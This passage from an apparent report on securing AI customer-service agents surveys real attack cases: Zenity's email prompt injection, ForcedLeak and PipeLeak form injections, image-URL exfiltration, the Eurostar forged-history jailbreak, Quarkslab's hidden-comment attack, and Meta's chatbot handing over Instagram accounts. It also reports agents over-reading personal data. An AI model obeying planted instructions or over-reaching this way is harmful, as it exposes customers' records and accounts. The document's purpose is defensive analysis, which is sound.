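- Ticket numbers that run in sequence let an attacker copy one message to a hundred ticket addresses and reach whichever conversations exist.

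Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies whose customer-service agents had these flaws, or say how many agents they tried or which attack earned which bounty. Their work shows that such flaws exist in working products, since companies paid for the reports, but not how common they are. Intigriti also makes its money from bug bounties.

### Are these just ordinary web flaws?

A security engineer could fairly object that these problems have little to do with AI. Developers have been forgetting authorization checks and inserting unchecked text into URLs for decades, and they know how to fix both mistakes. Two more reports from testing firms strengthen the objection, though these are again the firms' own accounts of unnamed clients.

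*We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI* (Rehme, Piontek and Marx) describes a review by Security Research Labs (SRLabs) of a large organization's AI assistant, which was open to the public internet but not a customer-service agent. The page's code contained the address of the server behind it, and the developers had left that server in debug mode, a setting that prints detailed error reports. One malformed request produced a report with the administrator's username and password. The administrator's panel gave access to every conversation and displayed live login tokens for the organization's Microsoft identity system. With one of these tokens, the testers could query profiles in a directory of millions of employee accounts, all without attacking the model.

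Sprocket Security tried prompt injections against an assistant that schedules appointments on a healthcare platform, and all of them failed. But the developers had let any logged-in user call the internal function that delivers the assistant's messages to the user's screen. The function accepted any session identifier without checking who owned the session, so a low-privilege user could post a message in somebody else's chat that appeared to come from the assistant. The attacker would first need the victim's session identifier, a long random value. Sprocket found no way to list these identifiers, but notes that such values leak through logs and support tools. The false messages never reached the model, which took its conversation history from a separate store.

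One way to judge the objection is to ask which parts of each attack would still work if the company removed only the language model.

| Attack | Underlying flaw | Without the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Employee profiles (SRLabs) | Debug mode on a public server | Works as before |
| False chat messages (Sprocket) | No check on who owns a session | Works as long as the chat channel remains |
| Phone-line takeover (De Ceukelaire) | Guessable secret, no lasting limit | Works as before |
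| Hidden second address (De Ceukelaire) | Unchecked text in a web request | Works only if another public form handles the address in the same way |
| Out-of-office reply (De Ceukelaire) | Email authentication taken as consent | Fails if a person reads the message and asks what it means |
| Export of all users (AppSec Labs) | Administrative function with no check on callers | Outsiders lose their way in, but the function remains unsafe |

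The objection is right about the first three rows. A company can therefore buy the most resistant model available and still lose its customers' data through a server nobody checked. But even in those cases, the assistant can make an old mistake more damaging. Rehme and colleagues observe that AI applications collect powerful credentials by design, because they need to reach documents, calendars and identity systems, so one leaked set of settings gives an attacker access to more than it would on a conventional website.

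In the lower rows, the agent itself adds to the problem. Most obviously, it gives the public a route to functions that only staff or other programs could use before. The export function was just as unsafe before the chatbot opened, but an attacker would have had to get inside the company's network first. A mobile app or a partner website can open the same kind of route, so this is a familiar mistake that agents make easier to repeat.

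Free-form input is a larger change from an ordinary web page. A web page can send an order number from a button, and although attackers can alter it, developers know which fields to expect. A customer can type anything to the agent, and the model then turns the message into values for a tool. A filter that checks only the customer's message does not check those values. This matters most for names, email addresses and open-ended searches. It matters less for values with a fixed form, since a rule requiring five digits works equally well on a person's typing and a model's output.

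Agents can also make calls that nobody listed in advance. On a website, developers write the request behind each button, so testers can repeat each request with another customer's identifier and check the response. AppSec Labs' client had no fixed list of requests to test, because its model composed them during the conversation. The shop's agent is easier to test because its four tools allow only four kinds of call, whatever the customer types. A tester can try each of them with order 48214 in an afternoon.

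## What read access exposes

Two of the shop's four tools, the customer search and the order lookup, only read data. A cautious shop might launch its agent with just these two, which would prevent anyone from using it to drain the refund budget. But the agent could still reveal a customer's address to a stranger, and the shop can't undo that the way it can restore a deleted record from a backup.

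### Two chatbots under attack

Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a chatbot that turned up in a routine scan of a client's public systems. It was a development version that logged every visitor in as an administrator. A tester at the firm spent an hour on prompt injection without success. The chatbot refused to reveal its system prompt in English, in Spanish, as part of a short story or in encoded text.

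The chatbot answered questions about how it worked. It turned users' requests into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and passed the queries to other programs that ran them. It also listed the tables those programs could open. It refused requests for server settings but ran almost any query about the data itself. When the tester asked for everything in a customer table, the chatbot replied that the table was too large and offered the first 100 rows. The tester accepted, and the rows contained real, highly sensitive customer data. The client took the site down the same day.

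A model that was harder to fool would not have helped, because this one was meant to fetch whatever data the user asked for and did so without being tricked. However, the client had put real customer data in a test system and left that system open to the internet. The tester was also logged in as an administrator throughout, so an ordinary visitor to a finished version might have received less data.

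The chatbot run by Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, was much worse at resisting attack but exposed much less. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports a test by Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners. Donald got past the filters by forging the conversation history, because Eurostar's server checked the signature on only the latest message. He then got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of its underlying model.

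None of this exposed other customers' data. A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM, for its article *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protects all data. Pen Test Partners did not try to reach other people's conversations, so the evidence for this is mainly Eurostar's description of its own system. Donald thought the bigger risk would come once the chatbot could handle personal data or account details. Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published them.

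The chatbot that better resisted injection was the one that exposed customer records, so a buyer who compared the two only on resistance would have picked it. Two cases with different testers and models are too few to show how much resistance matters in general, but in these two the loss depended on what the company had connected to the chatbot.

### How the data gets out

An attacker cannot use a record in the model's context until it leaves the company. The simplest route is the chat reply, which the company cannot disable because the agent's purpose is to reply to customers.

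Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows that an agent whose tool reads one record at a time can still expose several records. Researchers at the security company used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code platform for building agents, to make a travel-booking agent with invented customers and card numbers. They deliberately gave it a tool that fetches one reservation at a time. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the tool three times and returned the card details for all three. Each call was limited to one record, but nothing limited the number of calls or checked whose reservations they were.

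If the agent can send email, the attacker doesn't need to be in the chat at all. Microsoft had promoted Copilot Studio with a customer-service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. For Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, researchers made a simplified replica that acted on messages from anyone who wrote to its inbox. They connected it to Salesforce, whose software many companies use as their customer database, and attacked it by email:

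1. They got the agent to send them the names of its tools and of the files it drew on for answers.
2. They asked for one of those files by name, and the agent emailed back the contents. This file had only about ten rows, but the researchers put the limit at about 100 rows per attempt.
3. They told the agent to use its Salesforce lookup tool and send them the results. It replied with dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit in one email.

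No employee had to click on anything. Mitchell (2025) points out in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the records were harmless because the replica used a Salesforce test environment. The researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid them $8,000. Based on their tests, the researchers believe the fix is mainly a filter that recognizes injected instructions, and they expect differently worded attacks to get through. A filter also doesn't change the agent's access to Salesforce.

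Mitchell also reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public agents remain open to similar attacks. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the conference talk where the team presented this work, supports only the weaker claim that the team found 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. It doesn't indicate that anyone tested them all.

An agent whose tools can only read data may still be able to send it out through a link or an image in its reply. This is easy to overlook because links and images don't appear on the list of tools. To display an image, a browser sends a request to the image's web address, and the server can record the full address. If an attacker gets the agent to include an image whose address contains a customer's phone number, the attacker's server receives the number as soon as the reply is displayed. A link works the same way once someone clicks it.

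ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform Agentforce, used this exit. The security firm Noma reported it to Salesforce in July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected companies that used a public web form to collect the details of possible customers, known as leads. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker filled in the form and put instructions for the agent in the description field.
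2. An employee later asked Agentforce to process the new leads.
3. The agent carried out the employee's request and the attacker's instructions together, and looked up sensitive lead information in the customer database.
4. The data left in a request for an image.

Salesforce restricted which sites such requests could go to, but one domain on its approved list had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The attacker had no account and never spoke to the agent, which did the reading in a session that an employee had started.

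Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside an approved list. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates these fixes to 8 September 2025, about two weeks before the flaw became public.

A list of approved sites can fail even when the company owns or trusts every site on it. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which the victim first had to click a link. The victim's browser then requested an image from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which the browser's rules allowed. Bing's servers fetched the image from the attacker's site, using an address that contained the title of one of the victim's emails.

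Sometimes data can leak through the web page that displays the chat. Eurostar's page displayed whatever web code the model generated, although Donald tried only harmless examples in his own window. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a similar weakness in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. Researchers combined prompt injection with cross-site scripting, a flaw that makes a web page run an outsider's code. This allowed the theft of session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in. Lenovo has since fixed the weakness. A stolen cookie can let an attacker into systems that the chatbot has no connection to, so even a chatbot without lookup tools may still expose data.

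### The same theft by another exit

Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak blocked requests to unapproved web addresses, but attackers could still get data out through agents that could send email. In April 2026 the security firm Capsule published one such attack, called PipeLeak. As CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes, the attacker again puts instructions in a public lead form, and an employee asks the agent to review the lead. The agent then fetches lead records in bulk with one of its normal functions and emails them to the attacker.

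Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that his team found no limit on the amount of data leaked. "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM," he said, meaning the whole customer database. Capsule sells software that checks agents' tool calls, and it announced its first funding on the day it published the attack.

Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the exfiltration route "configuration-specific", because customers could choose to have an employee approve the agent's actions. Paz replied that an agent that needs approval for every operation is not really an agent. According to Claw Times, Salesforce then said it had fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default when agents send email. Paz's objection is weaker against this rule, because lookups stay automatic and only sending email needs confirmation. However, the safeguard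 works only if the employee notices that something is wrong with the email.

Capsule found a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Copilot Studio. The attacker wrote a fake system message in the comment field of a public form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected lists and emailed them out. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. It also reports that the software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the company did not react, because the email went through an Outlook action that the agent had permission to use.

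Capsule reported ShareLeak in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Claw Times reported that the patch did not fully prevent data theft. The VentureBeat article doesn't support that claim, despite its headline, because the leak it describes occurred in Capsule's tests of the flaw, not in a test of the patched version.

All of these attacks were demonstrations by security firms, so they are poor evidence of how often criminals steal data this way. They are more useful for judging the fixes, which stopped a particular attack by filtering the text or blocking a route for data to leave, but did not reduce the agent's access to the customer database.

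### Reading too much without an attacker

Agents also read private data that nobody asked for. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving models ordinary requests in eight areas, including online shopping, banking and healthcare. The model had six tools in each area, each with a list of the kinds of personal data it returns. For each of 240 requests, two people marked the smallest set of tools that its literal wording required, disagreeing at first on 22. The team then expanded the set to 720 by rewording the requests, so that a third were precise, a third moderately specific and a third vague.

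The team tested seven models from four Chinese families: three Qwen models, two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code. They divided the number of tools each model called by the number the request needed, so a score of 2 means the model made twice as many calls as necessary. With no special instructions, the average was 1.72, or about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. Scores ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for its successor, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The older model's low score is somewhat misleading, because it also missed more of the calls that requests needed.

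The wording of the request made the largest difference. Models called almost exactly the right number of tools for precise requests and 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones. When a user asked for "an update on my finances", only the current account balance was necessary under the study's rules, but one agent also fetched the savings balance, recent transactions, the list of cards and the full account details, which include an address and part of a social security number.

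Those rules are strict, and many people who ask about their finances would want to hear about their savings. Zhang and colleagues had people judge 340 of the extra calls from the user's point of view. The judges did not want 71% of them, were neutral about 17% and wanted 12%. Even when the request was vague, they did not want 64% of the extra calls. The strict rules therefore inflate the problem somewhat, but most of the extra reading was unwelcome by ordinary standards too.

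To explain the pattern, the team treats each tool as a bet. Let *θ* be the model's estimate of the chance that the request needs the tool. Leaving out a necessary tool costs *c*⁻, and calling an unnecessary one costs *c*⁺. Calling the tool is the better bet when the expected cost of leaving it out is greater than the expected cost of calling it:

*θc*⁻ > (1 − *θ*)*c*⁺, or equivalently *θ* > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁺ + *c*⁻)

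If a missing answer is four times as bad as a needless lookup, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the model calls every tool that it rates as more than 20% likely to be necessary. It therefore calls several tools for a vague request but only one or two for a precise one.

Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not look for such a calculation inside the models. It fits their other results. Giving the models more tools increased the extra reading at first, but the score levelled off at about 2 once they had 24 tools, presumably because most of the added tools were irrelevant to the request. Changing the randomness of the models' output made no measurable difference.

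Instructions helped only partly. Telling the models to access the minimum data and follow the principle of least privilege lowered the average score to 1.18, but they then made only 86% of the calls that requests needed. Telling them to state the user's intent before acting had almost no effect. In a separate test on moderate and vague requests, having four models justify each planned call slightly increased their access to unnecessary personal data. Having them justify their calls and then delete the unjustified ones reduced that access by 43%.

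Giving the model a list of exactly the tools the request needed worked best, bringing the score to 0.96 while preserving 95% of the necessary calls. But this requires knowing the right tools in advance. When the list also included unnecessary tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number.

For the shop, these findings are less worrying than the averages suggest. Online shopping scored 1.47, and the extra calls there exposed less personal data than in any other area, about an eighth as much as in banking. The study also measured how many kinds of data a model requested about the user, not whether it opened other people's records. If the person in the chat is the customer, they see a little more of their own account than they asked for. The extra data matters more if that person is an impostor, or if an attacker has planted text that could make the agent send the conversation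 elsewhere. The study did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it does not show how much their agents over-read.

### How many records a session can expose

A company can calculate the worst case for its own agent without knowing how often attacks succeed. For reads, the agent's reach in one session has a simple upper limit:

records exposed ≤ min(*N*, *c* × *r*)

Here *N* is the number of customer records the agent's credential can open, *c* is the number of calls the agent can make in a session, and *r* is the number of records each call can return. A session can expose at most the smaller of *N* and *c* × *r* records.

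Suppose the shop has 2 million customers and its service account can open all their records. The customer search returns up to 100 rows per call, and the software allows 50 calls per session. One session can then expose at most 50 × 100 = 5,000 customers. These numbers are illustrative, but a shop can look up its own in an afternoon. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

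| Set-up | Records the credential can open | Rows per call | Calls per session | Most records exposed per session | Sessions needed to reach every customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000,000 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 400 |
| One row per call | 2,000,000 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 40,000 |
| Five calls per session | 2,000,000 | 100 | 5 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Credential for one customer | 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 | One login for each customer |

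The last column assumes that no session returns a record the attacker already has. Limits on rows and calls slow an attacker down, which gives the shop time to notice, but a script can open 40,000 chats if nothing stops it. If a credential opens only one customer's record, repeating the session returns the same record, which is normally the attacker's own. The attacker has to log in as another customer to read that customer's data, so most of the protection depends on the login.

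The formula also fits the documented cases. Tenable's agent made three calls that returned one record each, exposing three reservations. Black Lantern's tester got 100 rows from one query. In Capsule's PipeLeak test, the researchers found no limit on volume, so they would have been limited only by the number of records the agent could open. At Eurostar, *N* was zero by the company's account, and breaking the guardrails exposed no customer records.

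Making the model harder to fool would leave the shop's limit at 5,000 records per session, while a credential that covers only one customer cuts it to one record. The actual loss will often be smaller than the limit, because an attacker may not be able to get out everything the agent can read. Zenity's researchers got only as many records as one email could hold. But the formula can also understate how serious a leak is, because it counts records and ignores what they contain. One exposed address may do more harm to a customer hiding from a violent ex-partner than 5,000 exposed delivery dates do to everyone else. The formula also leaves out answers that reveal something without returning a record. If the shop's agent replies "no customer found" to one email address but asks for a postcode after another, a stranger can tell that the second address belongs to a customer.

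## What refund, messaging and account-recovery powers expose

The shop's other two tools issue refunds and send emails. Suppose the shop adds a fifth that changes the email address on a customer's account, because the support desk spends hours helping people who have lost access to old inboxes. With these three tools, a stranger who steers the agent can change things as well as look at them, and the damage depends on the tool.

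A wrongful refund costs the shop money, which is the simplest loss to plan for because the shop can decide in advance how much it is willing to lose. A wrongful email harms whoever receives it. It comes from the shop's own mail system, so it passes the checks that catch forged senders, and a customer who inspects the sender's address will find it genuine. The shop cannot recall the email after delivery.

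Changing the email address on an account can do more harm than issuing a refund or sending a message, because the shop sends password-reset codes, receipts and fraud warnings to that address. A stranger who gets the agent to change it can take over the login and then pass later checks as the account's owner.

### Permitted steps in a harmful order

Suppose the shop's rules let customers change their email address if they can name a recent purchase.

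1. A stranger gives the agent another customer's name and asks about the latest delivery. The agent looks it up and replies that a blue coat arrived on Tuesday.
2. In a new chat, the stranger asks to change the email address on that account and mentions the blue coat as proof.
3. The agent saves the new address.
4. The stranger requests a password reset on the ordinary login page, receives the code and logs in.

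The agent followed the shop's rules for changing an address, and support staff routinely do the same lookup. The mistake was accepting a fact that the agent itself gives out as proof of identity. Testing each tool separately could easily miss this, and five tools make 20 ordered pairs. An attacker can also spread the steps over several chats, so software that monitors only one conversation may not detect the combination. The PipeLeak attack also combined two permitted actions, making Salesforce's agent fetch customer records and email them out.

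Software that monitors account activity instead of the chat can catch some of these sequences. In March, Meta (2026) described an AI system that had prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits. Meta noted that each change looks harmless on its own to a person reviewing the account. All three together can also be harmless, since someone who has just moved abroad might make them. It would therefore be more proportionate for the shop to hold the next refund for review than to lock the account.

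### The Instagram recovery tool

The same announcement launched the Meta AI support assistant worldwide. The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings, first on Facebook and later on Instagram, and typically replied in under five seconds. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with some cases in the US and Canada. Meta's *Customer support* product page also lists changing contact information and regaining account access among the assistant's functions. Meta promised that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, but its examples were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, not password resets.

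Within weeks, strangers were using an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts. Meta explained the flaw to state attorneys general in letters dated 5 June. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter to Nebraska, the company identifies the tool as High Touch Support and gives this sequence:

1. A person who claimed to be locked out asked the tool to send a password-reset link to an email address.
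2. The system should have checked that the address belonged to the account and rejected the request if it didn't. Because of a bug, it failed to do so.
3. The system sent the link to the address the person had supplied.
4. The person set a new password and could log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone.

An entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. It lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine.

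That total is an upper bound on the number of takeovers. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted people without two-factor authentication whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts a stranger had probably entered. Some owners may have reset their own passwords. The entry doesn't specify whether the total is worldwide, but it probably includes people outside the US, because Nebraska and Maine together had 67 affected users among about 3.4 million people, and that rate would give fewer than 7,000 nationwide. The total excludes people whose second factor kept the stranger out after a reset.

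An intruder could read direct messages, dates of birth and phone numbers, and see which other accounts the owner had connected. Meta told Nebraska it did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at. Some wanted the usernames. Hackers claimed to have taken short names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site. Press reports also listed the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora, a senior Space Force official and the Obama White House among those taken, although Meta disputes that hackers took the White House account this way.

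Two-factor authentication seems to have protected the accounts that used it. Meta said so, and the hackers who released a video of the method told their followers that the method failed on every account with a second factor. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, however, reported that changing the email address let hackers complete two-factor authentication. This may refer to the one-time code that the bot sent to the new address, which is not a second factor for the account. Tangermann also repeated a claim that the flaw had existed for several months. The official dates support only six weeks of abuse, though the bug may be older.

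According to its letter, Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made potentially affected users authenticate again. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

The public evidence doesn't show when the takeovers stopped. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, describes attacks lasting into the first week of June. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access on 2 June, a day after a spokesperson said the problem was fixed, and that hackers claimed the method still worked. But some of those users may have lost access because of Meta's new security check, and people selling stolen accounts had a reason to say the method still worked.

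### Where the check belonged

Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed the bug on "a separate code path". Press accounts say the chatbot did more than pass on an address. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that hackers asked the bot to link a new email address to someone else's account, and it did.

Bruce Schneier's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) quotes a description of a video in which a hacker allegedly disguised their location to avoid Instagram's automatic protections, then asked Meta's chatbot to add an email address. The chatbot sent a code to that address, accepted the code in the chat and displayed a button for resetting the password. IBTimes UK's *A Single Chatbot Request Was All It Took* adds that the news site TechCrunch checked the hacker's public inbox and found the code there.

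The missing check is in a different place under each explanation. If Meta's is complete, the tool only had to pass along an address, and the code behind it should have compared that address with the one on the account. This is a familiar API flaw, a missing authorization check, and the attack would have worked even if the model had been impossible to trick. But if the bot could add an address, a comparison at the reset step would have passed, because the hacker's address would already have been on the account. The check would have been needed before the bot added the address.

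Meta promised to verify email addresses "against existing account information" before any reset. That is enough if the tool could only send links. If it could also add addresses, an attacker could add one and then pass the check, unless adding an address required its own confirmation. Meta didn't mention added addresses in the letter, but its product page lists changing contact information among the assistant's functions, so the tool may have been able to add them.

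Both versions may describe the same event, since the hackers may have asked the bot to link an address when the software only sent a reset message there. Meta had a legal interest in describing a narrow bug, and reporters relied heavily on the hackers' own videos. In either version, testing the whole process with one unregistered address should have exposed the problem.

Schneier concludes that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery, because a company can block one trick but not the many others. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that bots can be persuaded, just as human support staff can. Replacing the bot with people would therefore not be an obvious improvement. The Next Web notes that thieves have previously stolen short usernames by bribing telecom employees.

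The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection and objects to letting a support bot hand over an account in one request. His view fits both explanations. Schneier's objection is strong against a model that decides who owns an account, but much weaker against one that only collects an address for other code to accept or reject.

### Asking the old address

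Before the shop's fifth tool saves a new email address, the software can send a code to the address already on the account and require the customer to enter it. According to press reports of the Instagram case, the bot asked for a code but had sent it to the new address, so entering it proved only that the hacker could read email sent there.

A commenter on Schneier's post suggested two safeguards. The API should send reset messages only to addresses the owner set up securely beforehand, and the model should have no direct access to the reset codes. Even if someone got the model to bypass the first safeguard, it would have no valid code to send.

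The shop shouldn't accept an email from the old address as confirmation, because an out-of-office reply also comes from there. It should ask for a code sent to that address, since entering the code shows that somebody read the message. The message should state exactly which change the code approves. The software should also send a notice to the account's other contacts, such as a phone number, so that an owner whose inbox has been compromised still has a chance to object.

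### A refund cap with numbers

Confirming a refund request through a second channel does little against a customer who falsely claims that a box arrived empty, because that customer owns the account and will confirm the request. The shop can instead limit how much it pays without further checks. That limit belongs in the payment software, which records what it has already paid, not in the model's instructions.

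Suppose an attacker uses 300 accounts, each with ten past orders of $80, and the agent accepts every false claim. Each row of the table adds one limit to those in the rows above.

| Limit in the payment software | Most that one account can take in a day | Most that 300 accounts can take in a day |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above the price paid | $800 | $240,000 |
| At most $50 per refund | $500 | $150,000 |
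| At most $100 per account every 30 days | $100 | $30,000 |
| At most $2,000 a day across the shop | $100 | $2,000 |

With the last two limits in place, the most the shop can lose in one day is:

daily loss ≤ min(*D*, *A* × *C*)

Here *D* is the shop-wide daily cap, *A* is the number of accounts the attacker uses, and *C* is the cap per account. A cap on each refund does little on its own to limit the total loss, because the attacker can request another refund for the next order. A cap per account limits these repeated requests, but the possible loss still grows with the number of accounts. If an attacker controlled 20,225 accounts, the number Meta reported, a cap of $100 per account would still allow a loss of just over $2 million.

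The shop-wide cap applies however many accounts the attacker uses, but it resets every morning. At $2,000 a day, the attacker could still collect the full $30,000 in 15 days. That gives the shop two weeks to notice, which helps only if somebody checks the totals.

A shop-wide daily cap on automatic refunds also affects honest customers. If they normally receive $1,500 a day, a cap of $2,000 leaves little room for a busy day after Christmas. An attacker who starts at midnight can use up the allowance before most customers are awake. Requests above the cap should go to staff instead of being refused.

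Refunds can exceed the allowance in two ways. If 50 chats request refunds at the same moment and the software checks the allowance for each one before paying any, all 50 checks may pass. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the amount before paying it. The software should also count refunds by the account's internal number, since one email address can have many spellings.

If refunds go only to the card that paid for the order, attackers have much less reason to steal accounts for refunds, because the money goes back to the real owner. This doesn't stop customers from lying about their own orders, and it fails when the card has expired. Those cases can go to the finance team.

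### Delays, reversals and human approval

A delay helps if the owner learns of a change in time to stop it. The shop could send delivery updates to a new address immediately but wait 72 hours before sending password-reset codes there. Meanwhile, it would send the old address a warning with a link to cancel the change. This protects active customers better than neglected accounts. The Obama White House account, for example, was dormant, so warnings about it might have gone unread.

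The shop can also choose actions that are easier to reverse. It can issue refunds as store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, whereas getting money back from a bank account may take a long dispute. It can save an email as a draft for an employee to send. Account takeovers are only partly reversible. Meta could cancel reset links and return accounts to their owners, but it could not undo an intruder's reading of private messages.

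Human approval suits actions that are rare, expensive or hard to reverse. Suppose the shop receives 400 refund requests a day and an employee needs three minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day. If only 40 exceed $50, reviewing those would take two hours, and the shop could also review any refund that follows a recent change of address. The payment software should hold these requests until an employee approves them through a staff login, so that a false report of approval from the model cannot release a refund. An attacker can also mislead reviewers about what they are approving, so the spending caps should still apply to approved refunds.

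### Customers who really are locked out

These controls delay honest users, and Meta's users had reason to want faster help. A proposed class action from 2024, summarized in *Meta Platforms Sued Over ‘Repeated Failure’ to Protect Facebook Accounts*, alleges that hackers took over hundreds of thousands of Facebook accounts while Meta gave the owners no way to get them back. According to the security blog Cybersecguru, quoted by Krebs on Security, recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. Victims of the 2026 takeovers told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human.

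In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta acknowledged that its support had not always met expectations. It also reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the US and Canada. The increase is relative, so a starting rate of 40% would have risen to more than 52%.

Meta credited easier account recovery to changes such as better recognition of familiar devices, clearer guidance and an optional selfie video to verify identity. The support assistant was still in testing at the time and had not reached Instagram. A company can evidently make recovery easier without letting a chatbot send reset links to an unknown address.

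Confirmation through the old address also locks out the real owner if a thief has already changed the address on the account, because the request then goes to the thief. The shop can reduce this problem by accepting earlier addresses for recovery for, say, 30 days after a change, though an owner who is away for a month may still be too late.

A sensible account-recovery process has a fast route and a slow one. Suppose 1,000 customers are locked out, and 800 can still use an email address or phone number that was on the account before the trouble began. The agent can help them recover their accounts in minutes, without an employee. The other 200 have to provide other evidence, wait three days and have an employee review the case. At 15 minutes per review, that takes 50 hours of staff time. The shop would need its own figures, but in this example reviewing all 1,000 cases would take 250 hours,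 so it shouldn't put everyone through the slow route.

The right evidence depends on the account. A selfie video may work for a person whose profile is full of photographs, but is little use for a brand or shop account with no pictures. The acceptable wait varies too. A customer who can't see old orders for three days can usually buy as a guest, while someone who sells through Instagram may lose three days' income. Sellers' accounts are also valuable to thieves, so a company that wants to restore them faster needs more staff to check claims.

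## Whose authority each call carries

Caps and delays limit what a stranger can take through the agent, but the service account can still open every customer's record. The shop can also change the credential so that each call carries the authority of the logged-in customer. The order API can then reject requests for anyone else's order, whatever call the model generates.

### One lookup, written two ways

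Suppose the shop's developers discover that anyone can read order 48214 by asking for it. They add a customer number to the read-order tool, and the API now returns an order only if it belongs to that customer:

```
read_order(customer_number, order_number)    (the model fills in both)
    send both numbers to the order API with the shop's service key
```

This looks like an authorization check, but the API is comparing two values that both came from the model. In a better version, the model fills in only the order number. The software takes the customer's identity from the login session, which the website created when the customer entered a password, and attaches a credential that is valid for that customer alone:

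```
read_order(order_number)                     (the model fills in one value)
    token = a credential for the customer logged in to this session
    send the order number to the order API with the token
```

Customer 7730 logs in to their own account and persuades the agent to look up order 48214, which belongs to customer 8112.

| Step | Shared service account | Customer's own authority |
|---|---|---|
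| The model generates | Customer 8112, order 48214 | Order 48214 |
| The software attaches | The shop's service key | A credential for customer 7730 |
| The API checks | Whether order 48214 belongs to customer 8112 | Whether order 48214 belongs to customer 7730 |
| Result | The record appears in the chat | The API refuses |

The stranger fools the model equally well in both columns, but in the right-hand column the model's output cannot change the customer number. The model can still supply the order number, because a customer with several orders has to be able to choose among them. The customer search, which could have supplied the number 8112, becomes unnecessary because the software already has the identity of the person it is serving.

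### Why a rule in the prompt is no boundary

A company could try to get the same protection with less work by telling the model to look up only the logged-in customer. The security firm Quarkslab tried this on a medical assistant it built for the test. The assistant's tool took a patient number from the model and returned that patient's history. The tester logged in as patient 1.

1. With a prompt that merely described the tool, the tester asked for another patient's history and got it.
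2. Quarkslab added a sentence that restricted the model to "the currently logged-in patient". The same request now failed.
3. The tester uploaded a web page that looked like a diabetes study. A comment hidden in its code told the model to fetch and print everything about patient 2, and the model did so.
4. Quarkslab went back to the weaker prompt and changed the tool instead, so that it compared the requested patient number with the one in the login session. The planted page no longer worked.

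The application was home-made and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Quarkslab shows only single attempts, so its demonstration does not show how often a current model would follow the hidden comment. The repair to the tool does not depend on the model, though. Adding a sentence to the prompt made the model less likely to request patient 2's records, while changing the tool determined what happened when it did.

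Quarkslab's shorter fix removes the patient number from the tool, which leaves less to go wrong. The advantage of keeping the number and comparing it is that each mismatch is worth logging, because an honest customer's chat should rarely produce one.

Both versions still have a weakness, because the check is in the tool's own code and the database connection behind it can open every patient's record. If a colleague later adds another tool and forgets the check, that tool will have the connection's full access. Having the API make the check for every tool is safer, but the API then needs a credential that identifies the customer.

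### Tokens that name the customer and the agent

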